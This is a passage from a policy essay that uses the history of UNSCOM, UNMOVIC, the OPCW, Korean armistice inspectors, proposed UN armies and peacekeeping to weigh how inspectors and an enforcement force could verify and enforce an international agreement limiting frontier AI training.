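The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It relied mainly on experts whom governments lent and paid. Its first head, Rolf Ekeus, came from neutral Sweden, and his successor, Richard Butler, from Australia. Their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the State Department, as he said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

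Iraq hid weapons and documents from the inspectors, so UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the Iraqi security units that organised the hiding. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation and that American officials confirmed it in January 1999. Ekeus said that the United Nations had controlled it. In an interview reposted by the Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, who led UNSCOM's work on Iraqi concealment, agreed but said the United States took it over in March 1998. From then on, UNSCOM may not have known everything the operation picked up. *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* (The Irish Times) reports that in 1998 an American device sent intercepted messages to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back.

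Gellman (1999) then reported in the Washington Post that the United States had run another operation without UNSCOM's knowledge. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Those communications had little to do with banned weapons but were useful for planning a war.

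UNSCOM's operations director, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who told him very little about the work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Gellman does not claim the quarrel was the reason, but a government that lends an inspector can always take him back.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. According to Gellman, American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspection and decided that discovery was unlikely.

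Nothing in these reports suggests that the spying made UNSCOM's findings about weapons false, and Iraq was in fact hiding things. But the United States had used the inspectors as cover, and the revelations let Iraq present its obstruction as self-defence. An Iraqi ambassador promptly said that they proved his country's grievances justified. Iraq had already shut out the inspectors after American and British air strikes in December 1998, but the newspaper reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back.

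### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The plan for the new body, which the United Nations (2000) published the following April, changed how it would hire people and handle intelligence:

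| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | UN employees from as many countries as possible |
| Pay | From the lending governments | From the UN |
| Intelligence | Passed in both directions | From governments to inspectors only |

UNMOVIC's staff were bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to seek or accept instructions from any government. The chairman could accept experts free of charge only in special circumstances. Governments had to send intelligence either to him or to a single office, which checked it and passed sensitive material only to people he named. Iraqi oil sales funded the commission, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, so no government could punish it by withholding a contribution.

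Even a one-way rule lets some information out. The plan allowed UNMOVIC to tell intelligence agencies what information it would find useful, and a request for photographs of a particular factory reveals that inspectors are interested in that factory.

The new hiring rules had drawbacks too. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, taking their knowledge of Iraq with them, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. Some Council members who wanted to placate Iraq also pressed Blix to keep out experienced arms control specialists, according to de Messieres's report on a discussion at an American think tank. Blix resisted, but the episode shows that an accused state's friends can try to weaken an inspection staff by influencing who joins it.

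UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002. According to a statement by Blix quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, by late January they had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and Iraq had let them into every site they asked to see, promptly in all but one case. The reforms may have helped, but the American troops gathering on Iraq's borders were probably a stronger reason for it to cooperate.

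Russia and France, which opposed a war, were willing to rely on UNMOVIC and wanted to give it more time. Their trust did not help Iraq, because the United States and Britain preferred their own intelligence. When the inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, the two governments treated this as evidence that Iraq was hiding them, and they invaded in March 2003. An American-led search after the war found no stockpiles either.

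### Naming the attackers in Syria

After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the OPCW sent a mission to investigate reports of chemical attacks there. The mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Syria's main ally, Russia, voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the United Nations and the OPCW, to identify the users.

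By late 2016 the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for a mustard agent attack. Their most important case was the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. On 24 October 2017, two days before they reported on it, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of their mandate and said it wanted to read the report first. The report blamed the Syrian government. In November Russia vetoed another American draft, then a Japanese one that would have given the investigators just 30 more days, and the mandate lapsed.

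Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, had taken no samples at the airbase the aircraft supposedly flew from, and had relied on evidence that passed through opposition hands. These were real weaknesses. The investigators had judged the town too dangerous to visit, and they acknowledged that some hospital records gave admission times before the attack. But they had chemical evidence that was hard to dismiss, because impurities in the sarin matched those in the Syrian government's stockpile. Better fieldwork would have removed some of Russia's arguments, but probably not its motive for objecting.

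The investigation's three leaders in 2017 came from Guatemala, Malaysia and Switzerland, none of which was fighting in Syria. Their nationalities did not make Russia any more willing to accept their findings.

Supporters of the investigation then moved it to the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its staff identify attackers. By January 2023 the OPCW's new team had blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks in 2017 and 2018. A year later it attributed another mustard attack to the Islamic State, so it did not accuse only one side.

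Syria refused to let the team in, and Syria and Russia rejected its authority and its conclusions. Most governments that took a position accepted the findings. In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians, but no single state could block it.

A dispute among inspectors gave Russia better material for attacking the OPCW's credibility than the vote had. Leaked documents showed that two former inspectors disagreed with the OPCW's report on an attack in the town of Douma in April 2018. The director-general replied that the two had not seen all the evidence. The team that later blamed the Syrian air force for the attack considered the two inspectors' main theory, that the scene was staged, and rejected it. If the OPCW had published the disagreement along with its original answer,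 the dispute would have been harder to portray as a cover-up.

Syria changed its position only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government began working with the OPCW. The findings had not persuaded Assad's government or its patron, Russia, but they gave everyone else an account to rely on, which Russia's 2017 veto would otherwise have prevented.

### Inspectors from third states

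The armistice that halted the Korean War in 1953 relied more directly on inspectors from third states. It created a commission of four nations, called "neutral" only because they had not fought in Korea. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The commission's joint teams were supposed to check that neither side brought in extra troops or new kinds of weapons.

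Each side had chosen its own pair of neutral countries, and the teams had equal numbers from each pair. The quarrel between the sides therefore carried over into the teams, which often split evenly. The Swedes and Swiss complained that they could not inspect freely in the North. In 1956 the American-led command made the teams leave the South, arguing that the inspections restrained only one side.

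Choosing only countries that both sides accept would avoid that, but few of them might have the necessary expertise. Most of the people who know how to train the most capable AI systems work for American or Chinese companies. A government such as Brazil's or Switzerland's could train inspectors to count chips and read power meters much sooner than it could find people who can recognise a disguised training run.

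### The inspectors of the International Superintelligence Agency

MIRI's September draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires both the accused state and its accuser to approve the agency's inspectors, which would make it harder for the accused to call them biased later. But the draft has no rule for what happens if the accused rejects every candidate. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, and drafters could make those lists binding before anyone is accused. If a list had 60 names and each side could strike out 15, at least 30 would remain, and the Director-General could choose the team from those.

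A host has 24 hours to admit inspectors, a delay that gives it more opportunity to destroy files than to remove chips. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would fill 125 standard servers, and the draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it while they wait. The cluster's owner, however, could erase the training records within minutes. Inspectors might then never prove what the cluster had trained, but they could still establish a breach, because an undeclared cluster of that size is itself illegal.

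The draft applies the lessons of UNSCOM less fully to staffing. The article creating the agency has no rule like Article 100 against taking instructions from governments. Each member would also send a representative to the division that decides which AI research to ban, so governments would have their own people inside the agency. Another division would receive intelligence from members and have to protect their secrets, but the draft does not forbid it to pass intelligence back. Drafters could copy UNMOVIC's rules on government instructions and on passing intelligence back almost word for word.

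Hiring independent experts would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An agency on an ordinary UN budget would be tempted to borrow experts from governments or companies, as UNSCOM did. But 100 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, much less than a large data centre costs, so governments that wanted an independent staff could afford one.

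Monitoring equipment needs as much protection from spies as the staff do. The agency would have cameras and sensors in data centres worldwide, and whoever built or repaired them could hide spying devices inside. Both blocs could examine the designs and take apart randomly chosen devices. But if Gellman was right about the relay stations, Iraqi technicians handled bugged equipment for months without noticing, so random checks would reduce the risk but not remove it.

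### American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but they could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the large volume of text.

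People with this much access could check compliance with rules that can't be enforced by counting chips. They could examine the jobs using the most computing power to see whether an AI system was designing its own successor. They could also check what a company was training an existing model to do, and allow training in medicine, for example, but forbid training in hacking. Choussat and Khoja argue that none of this requires new technology, because AI companies already record most of the information.

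One objection is that each country would be handing its most valuable trade secrets to its main competitor. Choussat and Khoja reply that each country would lose little, because employees talk and change jobs, and foreign intelligence services can bribe insiders or hack the companies anyway.

That reply is more convincing for general ideas than for everything an inspector would see. A thief gets part of the code and cannot be sure that it is current, whereas an inspector could read all of it every day. The country with the better methods would also reveal more than it learned. A cap on training would make those methods less useful while it lasted, but they would be very valuable if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors would learn how a company protects its systems, which would help their government sabotage those systems.

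Inspectors inside known companies would not see secret projects elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for those mainly through chipmakers' sales records. These should reveal large projects but could miss early research, which needs very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

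Machines might let inspectors check compliance without reading a company's secrets. Scher describes an AI system that would examine a company's code and report only whether it contained prohibited research. The inspectors would still need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have checked. A company could submit its records there, and the data centre would release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing in this way, but could after about five years of serious effort.

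Until then, the parties could limit what people see. Scher suggests that inspectors wanting to search private property or computers might need a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. The judge could restrict the search to the relevant machines, and the host could complain to the judge if inspectors went beyond the warrant.

Publishing evidence is a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for chemical weapons inspectors. Under the September draft, if a declared training run broke the rules, the agency would have to give every party enough information to judge the breach for itself, which would make the finding easier to believe. But if the evidence included a new and more efficient training method, it would show nearly 200 governments how to break the limits. The agency could instead publish the chip count and running time, and show the code only to a few reviewers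 whom both sides trusted.

### Matching the inspectors to the fear

A great power that mainly fears secret cheating by its rival should want its own inspectors at the rival's sites. It will believe them more readily than any international official, as the American and British reaction to UNMOVIC suggests. The November 2025 draft follows the same logic and has American and Chinese inspectors work in parallel. But if the two teams' reports conflict, other countries may believe their own ally.

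A government that is more afraid of spying or forged accusations is better served by an international staff that is paid independently and accepts intelligence from governments but gives none back. Such a staff also suits small states, which could not send inspectors to every AI power and would struggle to persuade others with their own evidence. The staff cannot make a power that is determined to protect the accused state accept a finding, but it can give uncommitted governments a reason to act without that power.

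Third-state inspectors are most useful to a bloc that expects its rivals to dominate the international staff. They could lead inspection teams or settle disagreements within those teams, provided both blocs had accepted them beforehand. Working alone, they would be a poor choice for detecting sophisticated cheating until more countries had the necessary experts.

An agreement could combine these arrangements by separating the collection of evidence from the judgment about it. An international team could run the inspection while one American and one Chinese observer watched it count the chips and copy the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets an accusing country send an observer to a challenge inspection if the host agrees. Each observer would sign a statement that the evidence was authentic or explain in writing why they refused. The international staff alone would decide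 what the evidence proved. If China's observer had signed the chip count at a Chinese site, governments friendly to China could still dispute the conclusion, but they could hardly claim that the United States had fabricated the count.

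## Who would serve in and command an enforcement force

Even a finding that both sides accept will not stop a training run if the accused government ignores it. In that case, under both of MIRI's drafts, member states would supply any force and could use it for their own ends, as happened in Korea and Libya. Since 1945, officers, lawyers and strategists have drawn up several plans for an international force that no bloc could control. The plans differ on whether soldiers should serve in national units or enlist as individuals, where they should be based, and who should command them.

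### Article 43 and the Military Staff Committee

The founders of the United Nations expected the Security Council to have troops on call. Article 43 of the Charter commits every member to make armed forces and facilities available to the Council, under special agreements to be negotiated later. A Military Staff Committee, drawn from the military chiefs of the five permanent members, would advise the Council and direct the forces. No state ever signed such an agreement, which is one reason the Council had to leave command of the Korean war to an American general.

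The committee tried to settle the general terms in a report of April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a legal commentary on the provision, reprints the report's 41 articles with each delegation's position. The Council provisionally adopted 25 of the articles. It then failed to agree on how much each permanent member should contribute, and never discussed the other 16.

The five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that they would supply most of the troops at first, in national units, and that only a Council decision, which any of them could veto, could send those troops into action. They disagreed about who would dominate the force once it existed and how hard it would be to send the troops home.

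The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to contribute equally, in total strength and in land, sea and air forces separately. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one power could send mostly ships and aircraft and another mostly infantry. Equal contributions would have limited each part of the force to five times what the weakest contributor could spare. If China could spare only 50 bombers, for example, the five together could supply 250, however many the Americans had. The Council could make exceptions, but any permanent member could veto them.

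Andrei Gromyko argued that comparable contributions would give some powers an obvious advantage, which they might use for their own ends. *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) traces this objection to a fear that the United States would turn a large force against the Soviet Union. The veto should have prevented that, but the Americans had the strongest navy and the most long-range aircraft, so a force built on comparable contributions would have needed their help to go almost anywhere.

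The two governments' estimates of the force required were also far apart:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 300,000 | 125,000 |
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 300 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 5 or 6 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 |

The Americans also wanted three battleships, six aircraft carriers and 90 submarines. They said the force had to be able to strike quickly at long range in any part of the world. The Soviets replied that a small force would do, because the only likely aggressor had been crushed and was under Allied control. Britain, France and China also wanted a smaller force than the Americans did, perhaps because they could not afford to contribute much.

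### Bases and withdrawal

The United States, Britain and China wanted every member to guarantee the force a right of passage and the use of its available bases. They would have let troops wait between operations in any territory to which their governments had legal access, including American bases overseas. The Soviet Union wanted troops kept inside their own countries, except in defeated enemy states. It pointed out that Article 43 mentions "facilities" but not bases, and Gromyko warned that strong states would use the demand for bases to put pressure on weaker ones.

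He had a point, but his alternative favoured his own side because Soviet troops could reach much of Europe and Asia overland, while American troops stationed at home would have had to cross an ocean.

The dispute over withdrawal is more useful to treaty drafters today. Under the text that the other four accepted, the force would leave "as soon as possible" after finishing its task, on dates set by the Security Council, so a permanent member that wanted its troops to stay could veto every proposed date. The Soviet text required the force to go home within 30 to 90 days of finishing unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member that wanted the troops gone could veto an extension. This was in effect a reversed vote, and a similar clause would have prevented the later trouble over the open-ended authorisation against Iraq. The Soviet text did not settle who would decide that the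 task was finished.

None of the five proposed weakening governments' control over their own soldiers. Each country would appoint the commander of its contingent, and the committee agreed that these commanders could communicate directly with their governments "on all matters". France and China also wanted the right to withdraw their troops in a national emergency, but the other three refused. Any of the five could have stopped such a force from moving, and only this would have kept one bloc from taking control of it.

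Even a tiny force without national units failed to win approval. In 1948 the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, proposed a guard of 800, with 300 permanent members and up to 500 reservists recruited from many countries, at a cost of up to $4 million, according to the UN document setting out the plan. The Soviet Union and its allies objected that the Charter allowed the UN to raise armed forces only through Article 43, where they had a veto.

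### Clark and Sohn's army of volunteers

When France proposed a force for the League of Nations in 1932, Albert Einstein argued that both its officers and its men had to be international, because national units would still depend on their governments. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, later turned that idea into a detailed plan. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) proposed a new UN Charter without a veto. Every country would keep only the forces it needed to maintain order at home, and a United Nations Peace Force would be the only real army.

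*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a critical study written for the American disarmament agency, gives the main safeguards in the book's 1960 edition:

- Citizens of any one country could make up at most 3% of the force.
- Citizens of the twelve most populous countries, including all of the permanent five, could not serve in the top command.
- The force could have no bases in those twelve countries. Its main bases would be on islands or peninsulas that were easy to defend.

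Sohn later suggested Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Madeira, Trinidad, Zanzibar and Ceylon. He also wanted a committee of five or seven people to command the force, so that no general could use it to seize power. Most members of the committee would come from countries outside the two Cold War blocs.

*Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) adapts the plan and changes several of its figures. No country could supply more than 5% of the troops, either overall or in the army, navy or air force, or more than 5% of the officers in any of these services. No unit of more than a hundred people could come entirely from one country. Everyone would enlist voluntarily, swear loyalty to the United Nations and promise not to take instructions from any government. A five-member military committee would run the force under a civilian council, and the General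 Assembly would control its budget.

A soldier who had served at least two terms (eight years or more) and been honourably discharged could settle in a country of his choice and become a citizen. That would give him some protection if his government regarded him as a traitor because the force had acted against it, but his parents and siblings would still be living under that government.

### How well the safeguards work

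A 3% limit on each country's share of the force would hold the permanent five to 15% between them, but it would do much less to restrain a bloc with many members. When the 1960 edition appeared, NATO's fifteen members could have supplied up to 45% of the troops and the Warsaw Pact's eight up to 24%. NATO now has 32 members, which could in theory supply 96%. Under the newer plan's 5% limit, twenty allied countries could supply the whole force. Small countries could not recruit enough people to fill their share of a large army, but they could fill their share of a force of a few hundred. A limit on national shares therefore needs a second limit on each bloc, and someone has to decide which countries belong to which bloc.

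Lopez-Claros and colleagues expect the force to work in English and would teach the language to recruits who did not speak it. Officers from English-speaking countries would probably still find promotion easier, an advantage that quotas would not show.

*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* doubts that a United Nations army would fight well, because soldiers' morale normally depends on belonging to a nation. Supporters often cited the French Foreign Legion, which recruited from many countries, but its senior officers were all French, it worked in French, and most of its foreign recruits hoped to become French citizens. Even so, France decided to disband the Legion's paratroop battalions in 1961 because it feared mutiny. The study also found no evidence that a committee could command an army in battle, or that officers from small neutral countries would have the experience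 to do so.

A state could also control the force through the supplies it provides. If the troops flew American aircraft, the United States could ground the aircraft by withholding spare parts. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would therefore equip the force with weapons surrendered by national armies, and let the United Nations make replacements in its own factories. They would spread the stocks over 11 to 20 regions, so that no country could gain an advantage by seizing those nearby.

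They put the cost of 800,000 full-time troops at about $150 billion a year, less than a tenth of world military spending in 2018. That figure depends on countries disarming. The force would have no nuclear weapons, so it could neither win a war against the United States, China or Russia as they are armed now nor credibly threaten one. An AI agreement would leave those countries' armies and missiles in place, so it could use Clark and Sohn's recruitment rules but not their answer to great-power resistance.

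Governments have refused to create far smaller forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?*, the Clinton administration declared in 1994 that it "does not support a standing U.N. army". In January 1995 the UN's Secretary-General suggested a reserve of national units, perhaps of battalion size, that would train to common standards but stay in their own countries until called. This would have saved time, but each government would still have decided whether to send its unit.

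### What McCloy and Zorin left open

In 1961, both superpowers briefly endorsed an international force on paper. That September, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, issued a joint statement of principles for complete disarmament. Under it, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for order at home and would provide "agreed manpower" for a United Nations peace force. The force would have "agreed types of armaments" and be able to deter or suppress any illegal use of arms. The General Assembly welcomed the statement in December.

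The word "agreed" left open most of the questions that the Military Staff Committee had failed to resolve. The principles did not specify whether soldiers would serve in national units, whether the force could have nuclear weapons, or who would command it. They required the arrangements to follow the principles of the UN Charter, a requirement Moscow could read as preserving its veto.

The two governments' detailed plans of 1962 showed that they had settled little. Under the American outline, the force would not be identified with any national government and, by the final stage, would be too strong for any state to challenge. The Soviet draft kept the troops under the Security Council and divided their command equally among Western, communist and neutral countries, in line with the Soviet proposal for a three-person leadership of the United Nations. The Soviet government feared American control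 of the force, while the Americans worried that the Soviets would paralyse it.

### Schelling's strategic problems

Most of these plans dealt with how to recruit and govern a force. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, asked how it would fight. His *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers a disarmed world in which an international force has to deal with industrial countries that once had nuclear weapons. Schelling did not expect to find an ideal strategy, because in his view even the American, British and Soviet governments struggled to find one for their own forces.

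Deterring a large country would be difficult even after disarmament. It would still have factories, millions of potential soldiers, and engineers who know how to make nuclear weapons. A force with only conventional arms would have to occupy the important sites before the country rebuilt its defences. A force with nuclear arms could threaten to destroy cities, but a government might doubt that an international council would order the deaths of millions of people because their leaders had broken a treaty. It might doubt even more that soldiers from dozens of countries would obey such an order.

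Where the force should be based depends on its strategy. Schelling discussed stationing it inside the large industrial countries, the opposite of Clark and Sohn's plan, and *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* considers this far more practical than using remote islands. Troops already in the country could reach a forbidden factory within hours, but the host's army or police could surround them just as quickly and cut off their food and electricity. Troops on Malta or Iceland would be safer from those forces but would have to fight their way into the country.

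A force made up of national contingents has to allow for some of them refusing to fight. If one bloc supplies a share *b* of the troops and an operation needs *N* soldiers, the force must have at least *N*/(1 − *b*) soldiers to carry on without that bloc. With *b* at 45%, an operation needing 10,000 soldiers requires a force of about 18,200. The extra troops help only if they can do the same jobs as those who refuse. If the bloc that refuses has all the transport aircraft, the remaining troops cannot fly to the operation. The Soviet rule of equal contributions in every branch had some merit here, although it would have kept the force small.

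Planning would cause trouble long before any operation. Schelling observed that some contingencies were too politically sensitive for NATO to openly acknowledge or plan for. An international force would have to plan attacks on its own members, using staff from those countries. If officers could report to their governments, as the Military Staff Committee agreed in 1947, the target would soon learn the plan. Barring them from reporting would mean that governments were paying for secret preparations against themselves.

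Schelling left open who would restrain the force. He joked that a distrustful political authority might copy the Roman senate during Hannibal's invasion and have two generals command on alternate days. Sohn's committee is a more serious version of this idea with the same drawback, since requiring more people to approve an order gives a violator more time before the force acts. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would instead require the force to get authorisation from the civilian authorities before taking any action, except in self-defence.

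That restrains the soldiers, but not a council that gives them a bad order. Schelling also argued that unless the force was purely ceremonial, it would need a strategy, and that the choice of strategy would become a central dispute in world politics. A bloc could gain a great deal by influencing that choice, even if it commanded no soldiers. For example, if the force trained only for operations against small countries, the great powers would be safe from it regardless of the treaty's terms.

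### Seizing a data centre

An AI enforcement force would have a much narrower job than Clark and Sohn's. It would only have to stop certain computers and keep them stopped, not govern territory or defeat an army for its own sake. A missile could do that at a large site, but it would leave little evidence, and the site could not be returned intact to an owner who turned out to be innocent. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose a suitable rule for prohibited installations in general, which is that the force should occupy them, and destroy them only if nothing else would stop the illegal work.

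Another of their rules fits AI less well. They want the force to give a warning and a show of strength first whenever possible. The operator of a weapons plant cannot move it in an afternoon, but the operator of a data centre could send a copy of the trained model abroad. The occupying team would therefore have to disconnect the site from outside networks as soon as it arrived, preferably before anyone inside knew it was coming. It would then have to:

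- stop the prohibited jobs, or cut both the main electricity supply and the backup generators
- copy the training records before anyone could erase them
- lock, disable or remove the chips
- guard the building for as long as the order lasted.

Most soldiers have no training in shutting down a data centre. The team would need electricians, network engineers and a few people who understood how developers train large models. It would need the people who understood model training most at a commercial data centre, where the same building might also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Cutting all the power would be quick, but it could harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. The specialists would also see valuable code, so the owner would care about their nationality almost as much as the soldiers'.

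The number of people required depends mainly on what the host government does. If it consents, perhaps because a company or criminal group is hiding a cluster on its territory, local police could secure the area and a few dozen specialists could do the rest. Lie's guard of 800 would have been large enough for several such operations at once. The League of Nations managed a harder task in 1934, when it sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch troops to keep order during a vote on the future of the Saar, a territory disputed by France and Germany. Both countries accepted the troops' presence, and neither supplied any of the troops. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, the force never had to use its weapons.

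If the host resists, the operation becomes an invasion, however small the target. The attackers might have to destroy air defences, fly in hundreds or thousands of troops, hold off the local army while the specialists worked, and get everyone out. Few countries could do this beyond their own neighbourhood, and only the United States could do it quickly almost anywhere. The United States could therefore vote for a contested operation in the council and still prevent it by declining to provide aircraft. It could also act against its enemies' data centres and find reasons not to act against those of its friends.

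The need to act quickly makes this dependence worse. The United Nations usually needs months to assemble a force after the Security Council authorises one, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could pass MIRI's proposed ceiling in about 12 days. Only a unit that had already trained together, with transport and legal permissions arranged in advance, could arrive in time.

Seizure may also be too mild to deter governments. As with sabotage, a government that would lose only the project may carry on unless it is almost certain to be stopped. A small force would therefore work best alongside penalties that do not depend on soldiers, such as a chip embargo.

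For operations with the host's consent, an AI agency could plausibly have its own unit that no bloc controlled. The agency might recruit 800 people individually, bar them from taking orders from governments, and limit each bloc to a quarter of the places in every speciality, so that no bloc supplied all the network engineers, for example. A few chartered airliners could carry the whole unit, so it would not need the American air force. The commander could come from a country that both blocs had accepted beforehand. American and Chinese members could record what the team did at a site, but giving either the power to halt the work would restore the veto.

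In the United States and China, the same specialists could work only with permission, because no international force could fight its way into either country. They might still be useful at declared data centres if both governments let them live nearby and hold some of the controls over the power supply. A government that wanted to break the limits could overpower them in minutes, but it would have to do so openly, and other governments would know at once that it had broken the agreement. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the soldiers of a hypothetical "Ruritania" would similarly have had to expel the international staff openly.

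## What United Nations peacekeeping shows about impartiality

Since 1956, governments have lent the United Nations soldiers for dozens of peacekeeping missions, but they have never given it an army of its own. Peacekeepers usually monitor a ceasefire. They stay in national units but serve under a commander whom the UN appoints. Both Cold War blocs, and many governments since, have accused them of taking sides, so their history helps show which safeguards keep a force acceptable to rivals.

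### Hammarskjöld's rules after Suez

The first armed peacekeepers went to Egypt in November 1956, after Britain, France and Israel had invaded it. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's Swedish Secretary-General, had the first of them there eight days after the General Assembly asked him for a plan. Two years later he set out what he had learned in the United Nations' *Summary study of the experience derived from the establishment and operation* (1958). His main rules were:

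- The host government must consent to the force's presence.
- Peacekeepers may never be the first to use arms, but they may defend themselves and the positions their commander has ordered them to hold.
- The force takes no troops from the permanent five, or from any country whose location or interests give it a stake in the conflict.
- It takes no part in internal conflicts and does not impose a political settlement.
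- All UN members share the cost on the normal scale, since otherwise few poor countries could afford to send troops.

These rules were fairly easy to follow in Egypt because the armies had already agreed to stop fighting. The peacekeepers moved in behind the British, French and Israeli troops as those troops withdrew, and did not force anyone to leave. Hammarskjöld warned that such favourable conditions would seldom recur. His rules were for a neutral force more than an impartial one, and he did not intend them for forces that the Security Council sends to coerce a state.

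The need for Egypt's consent gave Egypt a great deal of power over the UN force. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that when the UN command refused to let Egyptian planes land at an airfield it held in Sinai, he sent a battalion there and the command gave in. He said he got his governor into Gaza in much the same way.

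Hammarskjöld had tried to stop Egypt from ending the mission whenever it liked. In a memo reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*, he recorded telling the Egyptians in 1956 that their reasons for consenting would remain valid until the force had finished its task. But Egypt had formally promised only to act in good faith. In May 1967 Nasser ordered the peacekeepers out, and Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, agreed. Egypt and Israel were at war less than three weeks later.

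### How the Congo operation lost Moscow's trust

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened, and the mining province of Katanga had declared independence with Belgian help. The Congolese government asked for UN troops, and the United States and the Soviet Union both voted to send them. African countries supplied 12 of the first 14 battalions, according to the United Nations' yearbook for 1960. The force grew to nearly 20,000 (UN Peacekeeping, *Dag Hammarskjöld Commemoration*, 2001).

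Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, wanted the peacekeepers to end Katanga's secession. Hammarskjöld refused because he considered the secession an internal conflict, and Lumumba turned to the Soviet Union for aircraft. In September President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba, who rejected the dismissal, so both men claimed to speak for the government that had invited the UN.

UN officials responded by closing the main airports and the capital's radio station. The closures applied to both sides but hurt Lumumba far more. Kasavubu could still broadcast from a friendly country across the river, while Lumumba lost his best means of rallying supporters and flying in loyal troops. Within days Colonel Joseph Mobutu, who had American support, seized power and expelled the Soviet diplomats. Lumumba's enemies killed him in Katanga the following January.

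An AI agency could make the same mistake. If it ordered both sides in a dispute to switch off their data centres, a company that could move its work to an ally's facilities would suffer little harm.

Moscow decided, with some evidence, that the Americans had captured the operation. Andrew Cordier, the UN official who closed the airports and the radio station, was American, as were others among Hammarskjöld's closest advisers on the Congo. The United States also flew in many of the troops and paid the largest share of the cost.

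But the Americans did not simply control the force. In September 1960 the General Assembly backed Hammarskjöld's conduct by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and many newly independent countries voted in favour. After Lumumba's death the Security Council let the peacekeepers use force as a last resort to prevent civil war, and later to remove foreign mercenaries. In January 1963, two years after Lumumba's murder, they ended Katanga's secession, as he had wanted, although it had powerful supporters in Belgium and Britain. According to *The UN's First "Air Force"* (Dorn, 2013), the Congo mission was the only UN peace operation that had ever dropped bombs.

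The national contingents were also hard to control completely. Nasser told Khrushchev that his soldiers had refused an order to seize the airfield at the capital, Léopoldville, because it would have meant shooting at Congolese troops. Egypt, Indonesia and several other countries later withdrew their contingents in protest. Such refusals limited what a biased commander could do, but they would have limited a fair commander too.

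### Khrushchev's three-person leadership

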